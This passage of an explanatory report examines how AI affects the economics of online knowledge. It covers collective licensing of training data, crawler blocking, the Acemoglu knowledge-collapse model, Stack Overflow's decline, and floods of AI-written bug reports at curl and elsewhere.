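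In the real market, unlike the model, several AI companies compete for good material, which should push prices up. Creators can also sell directly to readers, and people wrote Wikipedia without payment. So free use would not end all writing, even though it does in the model. The model's result still undermines the idea that clear ownership would be enough by itself.

### Selling as a group

Farboodi and colleagues propose an intermediary that would sell many creators' work together, much as collecting societies license songs to radio stations. Because the intermediary would negotiate for all of them, an AI company could not play creators off against each other. It would charge a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for each piece of data, so that developers would still use plenty of data.

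It would then tax the income from popular material to pay a bonus for originality. Suppose one creator's work earns $1,000 and another's earns $200, and each work cost $360 to produce. A 20 per cent tax raises $240. If the first work scores 0.1 for originality and the second 0.9, and the bonus is proportional to originality times cost, the first creator gets $24 of the $240 and the second gets $216. The first ends up with $824, and the second ends up with $376 instead of $200, which is enough to cover the cost of the work.

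This scheme is preliminary, as Farboodi and colleagues say. Someone would have to measure originality, and creators could exaggerate their costs to increase their bonus. The conventional majority might also vote to abolish the scheme. Once AI companies are the main customers for some kinds of writing, the intermediary would have no other market price to use as a guide.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, make a similar proposal for a different reason. They argue that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero however much it cost to produce. They want journalists, researchers and other producers to form organisations that negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Unlike Farboodi and colleagues, who concentrate on a regulated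 body, they want many such organisations with lasting bargaining power.

News sites might get a higher price by selling as a group. Suppose ten sites report the same council vote and an AI company would pay $1,000 for any one account of it. Selling separately, each site would accept a few dollars rather than let a rival make the sale. Together they could ask for close to $1,000. But each site would gain by leaving the group and selling first, and if a site outside the group gave its account away, the company would have no reason to pay.

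Competition law normally bans competitors from agreeing to fix a price, so both proposals probably need exemptions. The ban makes sense because a strong group could charge more than its members need, and only the richest AI companies might be able to pay. Vincent and colleagues mention that governments have often dealt with the same problem by paying for research directly. That keeps the results open to everyone, though it would be a risky way to fund journalism about the government.

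### What closes along with the web

Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which both favour open access to information, distinguish two kinds of enclosure. In "extractive enclosure", dominant technology companies turn shared knowledge into free raw material and then keep others out, for example through exclusive contracts. In "defensive enclosure", owners restrict access because they feel exploited. The word "enclosure" fits an AI company paying a forum to refuse its competitors better than it fits copying alone, which excludes no one.

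Researchers can measure some of the ways websites defend their data from AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that appear in common training datasets. In a single year, robots.txt files had put about 5 per cent of the text in one major dataset off limits, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60 per cent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23 per cent in September 2023. Only 9 per cent of sites known for misinformation did so.

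These figures count requests to stay away, which crawlers can ignore. The burden therefore falls mainly on those who obey, including many academic researchers. Large developers already hold copies from before the restrictions and can afford licences for new material. A fee of $100 million a year is half a per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but a startup could not afford it. An owner can also refuse to license its data to a competitor. Thomson Reuters had denied Ross a licence (Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*), and Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026)).

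When publishers block crawlers, the public can lose access to a record of the web. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine lets anyone see old versions of web pages, including deleted ones. More than 340 American news sites, most of them local, now block the archive's crawlers, according to *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026). The publishers say AI companies could use the archive as a back door to their articles, but none has produced evidence that any company did. The New York Times was blocking one of the archive's crawlers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so fear of AI can't explain every case. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, said on a podcast that a senior researcher at the newspaper had thanked him for the service because it held documents the newsroom no longer had.

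Licences can also make material less open. Tumadóttir and Hinchliff Pearson point out in *From Signals to Infrastructure* that some open-access publishers now recommend terms that forbid commercial use and adaptations. Those terms stop a teacher from publishing a translation of an article, even though they may not stop AI training if a court considers it fair use.

### Whether the money reaches the people who write

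Some web data now has a price, but the money goes mostly to large owners. Book authors are the clearest case of writers being paid directly, through the Anthropic settlement and deals like HarperCollins's. Journalists benefit only if their employer spends the money on journalism, and the sums are small even for successful publishers. Amazon's payments come to about 1 per cent of The New York Times's revenue. A site that got all its visitors from Google searches and lost 19 per cent of its clicks, the average in the experiment on AI Overviews, would need a far larger share than that to replace its lost revenue.

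Small sites depend mainly on crawler fees, which work only if the crawler identifies itself and its owner would rather pay than find the same facts elsewhere. A specialist with unique information therefore has some bargaining power, but a site offering common advice, such as how to remove wine stains, has almost none.

Putting a price on web data can even discourage the unpaid contributors who write it. In 2024 Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free, agreed to sell OpenAI access to its content. Some contributors no longer wanted to add to the site, and some tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended several accounts.

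## How private AI use affects shared public knowledge

Protest is not the main reason people have stopped posting on Stack Overflow. Many of them now get their answers from AI.

Suppose an update to a phone's operating system breaks a programmer's app. In 2020 she might have asked about the problem on Stack Overflow. She would only have wanted to fix her own app, but the question and answer would have stayed online for anyone who had the same problem later. Today she works through it with a chatbot and publishes nothing. If the chatbot can already solve the problem, other people lose little, because they can ask it too. But if she needs an hour of testing to find out what the chatbot got wrong, the next person may have to repeat the same tests.

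The programmer has lost nothing, so she has no reason to complain or switch to another product. The people who would have found her post don't know it is missing. Stack Overflow's owner loses some advertising income, but readers never paid for the answers, so neither that income nor any price measures what they lose.

### Learning that also helps other people

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect. In the model, a good decision needs both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case and is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

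When people work on a problem themselves, they learn about their own case and add a little to general knowledge. AI advice gives them information about their own case without adding to general knowledge.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is higher when estimates are closer to the truth. In slightly simplified notation, what a person knows about their own case is:

Y = Y₀ + be + A

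Y₀ is what the person knows without trying, e is their effort, b is how much they learn per unit of effort, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. A higher Y makes them more likely to judge their case correctly, but each extra unit of Y helps less than the one before.

People increase their effort until the benefit to themselves of a little more no longer exceeds the cost. If a decision succeeds only when both kinds of knowledge are right, and a success is worth 1, that point is:

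G(X) × b × g(Y) = e^(α − 1)

X is the community's stock of general knowledge, and G(X) is the chance that it gives the right answer. g(Y) is how much a little more precision improves someone's judgement of their own case. The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort, and α controls how quickly that cost rises. Better AI advice increases Y, which reduces g(Y) and makes effort less worthwhile. A larger stock of general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because people can make better use of what they learn about their own case.

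The third equation gives the stock of general knowledge in the next period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + cNe) + D

N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and c is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds. D is how much the world changes each period, as new diseases appear or software updates break old fixes. The externality in the model is that people ignore their own contribution to X when choosing how hard to work, because each contribution is so small.

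### When general knowledge can collapse

The model has two main steady states. In the high-knowledge state, people learn enough to replace knowledge that goes out of date. In the other, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, there is no general knowledge. Without it, nobody has a reason to learn about their own case, so nobody produces more.

Whether a community's general knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, and a small stock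 disappears. If it is below 4, a small stock recovers, although better AI advice still lowers the level it recovers to.

When the elasticity is above 4, a tipping point also separates the two states. A community that starts above it moves towards the high-knowledge state, and one that starts below it collapses. As AI advice becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the high-knowledge level falls until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the community collapses wherever it starts.

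The table shows this with invented numbers. The elasticity is 5 (α = 1.2), a million people pool what they learn, D is 0.1, and Y₀, b and c are all 1. Effort is so small here that its cost doesn't affect the figures.

| Chance of judging one's own case correctly, with AI advice | Chance that general knowledge is right | Chance that both are right | Tipping point for general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
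| 68% (no AI) | 99.8% | 68% | Under 0.1% |
| 75% | 99.8% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 85% | 98% | 84% | 3% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 28% |
| 95% | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Collapse from any start |

When AI advice raises people's accuracy about their own cases from 68 to 80 per cent, they put in about 94 per cent less effort. This does almost no damage to general knowledge, because a million people together still learn more than enough. But when better advice raises accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, the chance that general knowledge is right falls by about 19 percentage points.

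Decisions are best when people judge their own cases correctly about 86 per cent of the time. When that share reaches just under 91 per cent, the high-knowledge state disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak, under a mild condition on what people know without trying. Each improvement in advice adds less than the last, while each loss of general knowledge does more damage as that knowledge becomes scarcer. For some parameter values the peak is at zero, so any AI advice is harmful in the long run.

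Better pooling always helps in the model. It gives everyone more general knowledge and, unlike AI advice, makes their own effort more worthwhile. When AI advice is 90 per cent accurate, pooling the knowledge of two million people instead of one million would raise the chance of a good decision from 72 to 82 per cent. But pooling can't compensate for ever more accurate advice. Even with ten million people, the high-knowledge state would disappear once the advice was about 94 per cent accurate.

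Acemoglu and colleagues also consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice. A regulator would first suspend the advice while general knowledge recovered, then permanently allow advice up to the best level of accuracy, which is 86 per cent in the example. In practice the regulator would have to know that level. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no developer would want to make its product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a common limit or check that others kept to it. Better pooling is a safer aim because it helps whatever the elasticity is.

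### How realistic the collapse is

Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of learning effort with respect to its reward. At an elasticity of 4, which is very high, halving the reward for learning would cut effort by about 94 per cent. That is plausible for someone looking up a computer command, but less so for a doctor, who has to complete years of training and can lose a licence for careless work. The elasticity probably varies widely between fields, so one field could collapse while another hardly changed.

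The limit of 4 also depends on how closely general knowledge follows effort. In an extension of the model, if the contribution to general knowledge varies with the square of effort, an elasticity above 2 is enough. This could happen if the last hour someone spends on a problem is the one that teaches them something new.

The basic model also assumes that only people produce general knowledge. This is no longer true in mathematics, where AI systems have solved several long-standing problems and software can check a formal proof without a human expert. Kallel and El Louadi give another example, AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist.

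Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model with "synthetic data", a fixed amount of general knowledge that AI adds in each period, so the stock of general knowledge can never fall to zero. They stress that better AI advice still reduces human effort and lowers the stock, which is correct if AI's own contribution stays the same. But AI systems that give better advice may also discover more, and this can easily add more to the stock than the reduced human effort takes away.

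In the example, suppose AI adds about 12 per cent as much general knowledge each period as people produced when accuracy was 85 per cent. At 95 per cent accuracy, the chance of a good decision is then about 86 per cent instead of zero, slightly above the highest it reached without AI discoveries. The prediction of collapse is therefore fragile in fields where AI does even a modest amount of original work.

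In other fields, new knowledge has to come from people's experience. An AI system can't work out by reasoning alone how a tax office will apply a new rule or whether a drug makes some patients dizzy. Programming is in between. An AI agent can run code to check a fix, so it can discover things that nobody has written down. But others benefit only if somebody shares the result.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

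The best early evidence comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. They chose Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a similar Chinese site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. They chose two mathematics forums because early ChatGPT was bad at advanced mathematics.

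Stack Overflow's weekly questions and answers fell by about 25 per cent relative to the comparison sites within six months of ChatGPT's release, and by 15 per cent on average over the period. Some people on the other sites probably used ChatGPT too, so the true effect may have been larger. But the comparison can't rule out problems that affected only Stack Overflow, which was already shrinking.

The number of new questions has since fallen almost to zero. The figures below come from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which uses Stack Overflow's public database.

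| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

If questions had kept falling after November 2022 at their average rate since March 2014, there would have been about 82,000 in September 2026. The earlier decline therefore explains little of the later one. AI tools spread among programmers during the later decline. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of developers in its survey used AI tools in 2023 and 79 per cent in 2025.

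Easy questions declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The fall in easy questions was concentrated in topics people had already discussed a great deal, where AI models had the most text to learn from.

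The total number of questions was shrinking fast. If these shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen by about 86 per cent, from about 16,000 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, even as their share more than tripled.

Users who had mainly answered questions also posted fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, according to *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026), which followed users until November 2023, a year after the release. Users who had mainly asked questions asked fewer. They answered more on average, partly because people who rarely answered had stopped altogether, which raised the average for the rest. But their answers looked more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

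It is less clear whether experts left faster than others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in the first six months, posts by the most experienced users fell by about 15 per cent and those by users with some experience by about 22 per cent. A later study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing faster and faster, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Both findings could be true if experts were slower to leave at first.

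An experiment from just before ChatGPT's release suggests why such a decline could cause further decline. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions on Stack Overflow. Within four weeks, 18.4 per cent of the people who had asked those questions had answered someone else's, compared with 16.3 per cent of a control group. Much of this effect seems to have arisen because the upvotes made the questions more visible, so the people asking them were more likely to receive help. If receiving help makes people more likely to give it, each person who stops answering also makes others less likely to answer.

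### Communities that lost less

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a marked fall in questions on Stack Overflow but no effect on Reddit communities that covered similar topics.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested this more carefully. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5 per cent relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error was wide enough to include no change, but not a fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

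Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect. It still showed large differences for some types of community. Posts in communities for casual curiosity, for example, fell by 18 per cent relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling that fast for years. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that similar drift could explain the declines other researchers reported, including the 25 per cent fall on Stack Overflow. This is a good reason to treat the 25 per cent figure with caution, but slow drift can't explain a fall of 99 per cent in under four years.

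The first six months also came before most people used AI. From 2021–22 to 2024–25, posts in Reddit's advice communities rose 24 per cent relative to those in the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute this rise to ChatGPT, because Google had begun to send people to Reddit in new ways. AI-written posts could also hide a fall in human ones, but they estimate that the AI-written share grew only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities. People may have kept posting on Reddit because they go there for company and shared experience as well as facts.

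Wikipedia has lost some search traffic and some contributions. Kim and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and others, which found that views and edits fell more for articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers. Wikipedia still has many active editors, perhaps because people never wrote encyclopedia articles mainly to get their own questions answered.

Contributors can also leave because they object to how AI companies use their work. Wachs and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Peukert and others of Unsplash, a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. The study found that photographers uploaded less and left the site at higher rates after their pictures were included in a dataset for training AI. These photographers were not asking questions that a chatbot could answer, so this is a separate problem. Payment or a right to refuse this use of their work might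 bring them back.

### Whether the knowledge is lost

Stack Overflow's head of community says that predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). The existing answers are still online, but they will go out of date as software changes, and 969 questions a month can't cover much of what is new.

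ChatGPT was replacing useful posts as well as poor ones even in its first six months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no change in the votes that posts received, and they cite an estimate that exact duplicates were only about 3 per cent of posts. Many of the missing questions may still not have been worth asking in public, and the findings on easy questions support this. Another question about how to sort a list adds little, and a chatbot that answers it saves volunteers time.

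People may also still be working out the same problems elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi suggest private chats and companies' internal wikis, and point out that a count of posts on one website can't show whether knowledge has moved or was never produced. The loss to the public depends heavily on where the knowledge has moved. If programmers now publish their fixes alongside their code on another open site, the public has lost little. If a company keeps them in an internal wiki, its own staff benefit but students and small competitors do not.

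People may also use the time they save to solve harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi cite studies in which AI made customer support staff and professional writers more productive, and argue that the model leaves out how people use that time. Kim and colleagues found that users who mainly answered questions were also the most likely to ask about new and fast-growing topics. But the estimated fall in advanced questions suggests that any extra work on hard problems is not appearing on Stack Overflow. To settle this, researchers would need to count useful contributions, including code and documentation, across many public sites. They could also compare companies that adopted AI tools at different times, which would help them estimate the elasticity of effort as well.

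In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics said similar things about printing and the internet. Kallel and El Louadi think this record should make people more sceptical of such warnings about AI. But they also note that AI can do the reasoning itself, whereas books only store the results.

If a loss of shared knowledge eventually harms AI, AI advice should get worse in fields where people have stopped publishing what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi regard this prediction as the one most likely to prove the theory wrong. It goes beyond the basic model, which treats the accuracy of AI advice as fixed. Programming is the obvious test, and AI has become far better at it while people have largely stopped posting on Stack Overflow.

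### Where the knowledge goes

Vincent and Pham offer an explanation for this in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*. People who program with AI agents leave detailed records of what they tried, what failed and what worked. AI companies can train new models on these records unless the user has opted out. On Stack Overflow, a small minority of users wrote most of the answers, but almost everyone who uses a coding agent produces such data.

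In effect, each user helps the next one through the AI model instead of through a website. A programmer who corrects an agent's mistake today may spare thousands of people the same mistake after the next round of training. This form of pooling could involve more people than Stack Overflow ever did. In another extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues find that pooling has to improve very quickly as AI becomes more accurate if general knowledge is to be preserved. With an elasticity of 5, pooling would have to grow about twelvefold for each added unit of precision. A unit is roughly the step from 68 to 84 per cent in the table.

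Vincent and Pham call the result a "quasi-enclosure". Anyone could download Stack Overflow's answers and build something with them, but only the AI company holds the full collection of its users' records. The company sells access to the resulting model cheaply or gives it away. Economists call such a model a club good because its owner can exclude people, even though one person's use leaves no less for others. The public keeps most of the benefit only while access stays cheap. Vincent and Pham imagine a company replacing a $200 monthly plan with a $100,000 one for employers who want to automate whole jobs.

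Competition between AI companies makes such a price rise less likely, and models that anyone can download are a cheap alternative. But private records favour companies that already have many users, because a new competitor can train on public answers but not on a rival's conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned of this advantage in 2024. A company with enough private data also has less reason to help keep public forums running.

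Some of this knowledge could return to the public. Vincent and Pham suggest rules that would let users export and share their records, and publicly funded computing to keep access to AI affordable. Shared records would need careful checking, because conversations with an AI agent can contain passwords, customers' details and trade secrets.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) proposes that an AI company send a forum some of the questions its model could not answer, and that the forum choose which to publish. Volunteers' answers would help the company improve its model, and the forum would get interesting questions and more visitors. Neither side would pay the other, because Fono and colleagues fear that volunteers would stop helping if the forum sold their work. Stack Overflow's contributors reacted in much the same way to its deal with OpenAI.

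The AI company and the forum would want different questions. The company learns most from questions that confuse its model, but these may be too obscure to interest many readers. Fono and colleagues simulated the exchange using three small open models and real questions from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. When neither side revealed its private information, the AI company got 51 to 63 per cent of the benefit it could have had if both had shared everything, and the forum got 58 to 70 per cent.

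The simulation measured a question's benefit to the forum by how many people had viewed it, and its benefit to the AI company by how poorly the company's model predicted its wording. No volunteers took part, so the simulation left open the harder problem of whether people would answer questions from a company that keeps the improved model for itself. They might be more willing if the company had to publish something in return.

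That could take fairly little effort, because AI also makes it easier to write things down. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could help a programmer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can reuse. If the programmer in the first example could check and publish such a draft in two minutes, the next person might not have to spend the hour. She would still gain almost nothing from those two minutes, so her employer or the AI company would probably have to make publishing the default. The draft would also need a forum whose readers could tell it apart from untested machine-written answers. Such answers may already be common. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) found that words AI models overuse became about 14 per cent more common than expected in answers on 170 of the network's other sites by the second quarter of 2023, although many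 of those sites had announced bans on AI-written answers.

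## What happens to reviewers, maintainers and readers when text costs almost nothing

Many Stack Exchange sites banned AI-written answers partly to protect the volunteers who had to check them. Writing an answer used to take longer than judging one. That effort limited how much people posted, and it suggested that the author thought the answer was worth writing. An AI model can now produce a confident-sounding page in seconds, while a reader may need an hour to check whether it is right.

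The change is easiest to price in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws in software. Suppose a weak report has a 2 per cent chance of earning a $100 reward, so the sender can expect $2 from it, and checking it costs a reviewer $40. If the report takes $50 worth of time to write, it isn't worth writing. If an AI model writes it for $0.50, the sender expects to gain $1.50, and the reviewer still spends $40.

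The reviewer could ask for a deposit and return it only if the report is valid. The sender of a weak report would lose the deposit 98 times in 100, so any deposit above about $1.53 makes sending it a losing bet. More generally, a report pays only if:

chance of being valid > (writing cost + deposit) / (reward + deposit)

| Deposit | Lowest chance at which a report pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
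| $1.53 | 2% |
| $5 | 5% |
| $40 | 29% |
| $100 | 50% |

A deposit can also be too high. If finding a real flaw is worth $1,000, spending $40 to check a report is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 4 per cent, and a deposit of about $3.65 would stop only the reports below that level. The deposit of about $100 that Cohen suggests in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* would block many useful reports in this example, but with a $10,000 reward it would stop only those with less than a 1 per cent chance of identifying a real flaw.

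Two cryptocurrency projects have tried charging people who submit bug reports. According to Decred's *Bounty Program Resumes* (2026), reporters must now deposit $5, which they get back if the report is valid and may get back if they made an honest mistake. Ethereum requires reporters to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency first and gives no refunds. People with valid reports therefore pay too, but the project gains nothing by rejecting a good report, whereas a project that keeps deposits does.

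Ethereum also discards any report without a working demonstration of the flaw, and this rule may matter more than the fee. If software can run the demonstration, a check might cost $1 instead of $40, and would then be worth doing even for a 2 per cent chance of finding a $1,000 flaw.

### Two models of information pollution

Someone searching the web can't ask every publisher for a deposit. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, model a market in which AI-made content makes everything harder to find. The benefit a reader gets from an item is:

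U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is the item's quality, θ is how much the reader cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the harm from clutter, where D is the amount of AI-made content, β is how much clutter bothers people, and η sets the scale. This harm affects every reader, including those who only want work by people. A producer deciding whether to use AI considers only its own profit.

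The tax that would correct this equals the harm done by one more unit of AI content, βη/(1 + ηD), where D is the amount of AI content. If β is 2 and η is 1, the tax is 2 when there is no AI content, 1 when D is 1 and 0.67 when D is 2. It falls because, in the model, each extra unit does less harm than the one before. On congested roads, each extra car usually adds more delay than the one before. Nobody has measured which pattern clutter follows, so the formula is a poor guide to setting a real tax.

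Zhang and Zhang tested the model only in a simulation, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. At high values of β, welfare rises and then falls as AI content spreads, but they chose β to produce that shape. In their main comparison, AI more than tripled welfare despite the clutter, because many consumers could afford something they had previously gone without. The paper reports a 72.3 per cent fall in the average price, but the prices and market shares in its results imply a fall of about 42 per cent.

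The same two economists model producers, readers and a platform in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*. They measure pollution as poor content's share of what readers see, after the platform has filtered out some of it and decided how prominently to show the rest. When the simulated cost of AI fell from 1.4 to 0.6, that share rose from 57 to 95 per cent. The best combination of policies raised welfare by 2.3 per cent but lowered the share only from 77 to 75 per cent. This model's parameters don't come from real data either.

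The share is still useful for thinking about filters. Suppose a search engine finds 100 good pages and 900 poor ones, and its filter removes 90 per cent of the poor ones. Readers then see 190 pages, of which 90, or 47 per cent, are poor. If cheaper writing raises the number of poor pages to 9,000, the same filter lets through 900, and the poor share rises to 90 per cent. To bring it back to 47 per cent, the filter would have to remove 99 per cent of the poor pages. As in Gordon's fishery, the fall in cost brings in more producers, and here the filter's owner has to keep improving the filter in response.

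### A flood of accurate reports

curl is a free program for moving data across the internet, and billions of devices contain it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of the reports it receives. Its bounty began in 2019 and found 81 real vulnerabilities for just over $90,000, or about $1,100 each, as Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, explains. But by July 2025 about 20 per cent of that year's reports were AI "slop", and only about 5 per cent described a real vulnerability.

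At that time curl received about two reports a week. Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability.

curl tried several cheap remedies. It asked reporters to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the news site LWN. It banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards altogether.

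By April the slop had almost gone. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities back at 15 or 16 per cent, slightly above its level before AI. If each report took as long to check as before, reviewers now spent roughly 10 to 80 hours for each real vulnerability. But reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate.

Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people from submitting weak reports in the hope of payment, but AI models also got much better at finding flaws over the same months. Google's experience suggests that better models did not solve the problem everywhere. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty because invalid AI submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers.

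curl's volume kept growing. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that reports were arriving more than once a day, four to five times as often as in 2024. In his weekly update of 24 October, Stenberg described a run of days with about ten new reports each. At the old rate of work, that would take 15 to 120 hours a day, for a security team that had seven members in 2025.

*ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) rejects the advice in its title because these reports are usually accurate, and ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed. Many reports now include a program that demonstrates the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a flaw.

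In early November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which a curl maintainer had signed up for, emailed the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, since the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Even a fairly accurate scan can therefore leave a small team with weeks of sorting and repairs.

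This is an unusual externality, because a good report creates work for the maintainers but also benefits everyone who uses curl. A charge on reports would reduce the work, but it would also discourage good reports. It would make more sense for curl's users to pay for more maintainers.

curl's users had a chance to do that in July 2026, when the project accepted no vulnerability reports for a month, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, had announced. Companies with a support contract would still get help. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, but no new customer signed up, according to Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected someone else to pay, since a fix for one customer reaches every user for free. A month is too short to tell these apart, but it produced no sign of a market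 price for maintainers' time.

### Closing the door to strangers

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says over 90 per cent of recent submissions were below the two highest severity levels. Public reporting spreads the work but also shows attackers the smaller flaws before a fix is ready. curl also limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

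Other projects rely more on knowing who someone is. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In January 2026 tldraw, which makes drawing software, began automatically closing code changes proposed by outsiders. The terminal program Ghostty adopted a system in which existing contributors vouch for new ones.

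These rules save time because reviewers can reject a stranger's work without reading it. They also exclude careful beginners. Many maintainers started by sending a small fix to a project where nobody knew them, so a project that turns beginners away this year may have fewer reviewers in five years. That loss won't appear in the project's current workload, which makes the rules look more successful than they are.

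### Bookshops, music, search and email

Commercial platforms have more money than volunteers and usually have customers to lose. In September 2023 Amazon limited people who publish their own e-books to three new titles a day. The limit prevents anyone from uploading hundreds of books in an afternoon, but still allows more than a thousand a year. Amazon also began asking authors whether AI had written a book, but it did not show shoppers the answer, so they could not use it to decide what to buy.

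The French music service Deezer labels AI-made tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. In November 2025 it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, around a third of all new music, up from 10,000 in January. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, generated by software to collect royalties. It doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent.

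Deezer has therefore protected its listeners fairly well without reducing the number of uploads. Uploaders have little reason to stop, because a distributor can send the same track to many music services at once. A track that earns nothing on Deezer may still earn something on a service with weaker rules, and including Deezer costs almost nothing.

Web search has a similar gap between what people publish and what others see. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles and classed about half of the new ones as AI-written. In a separate check, it classed 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's results as human-written. AI detectors make mistakes and these figures are more than a year old, but they suggest that Google was filtering out much of the AI-written text. Google loses users if its results get much worse, though it also earns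 advertising money on many of the pages it would need to demote.

Nobody protects readers who reach a page through a link outside a search engine, or small sites whose good new pages look like thousands of poor ones. When a search engine can't easily measure the quality of writing, it may favour sites with an established reputation. This helps readers on average, but makes it harder for new sites to attract readers.

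Email has been almost free to send for decades. In 2008 researchers infiltrated a spam network and found that about 350 million messages led to only 28 sales. Spam could still pay because each message cost so little. Email providers responded with filters, and Google says Gmail's filters stop more than 99.9 per cent of spam. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have also required bulk senders to prove their identity and keep complaints low. A sender's good record works somewhat like a deposit, because a company that annoys people can lose access to their inboxes.

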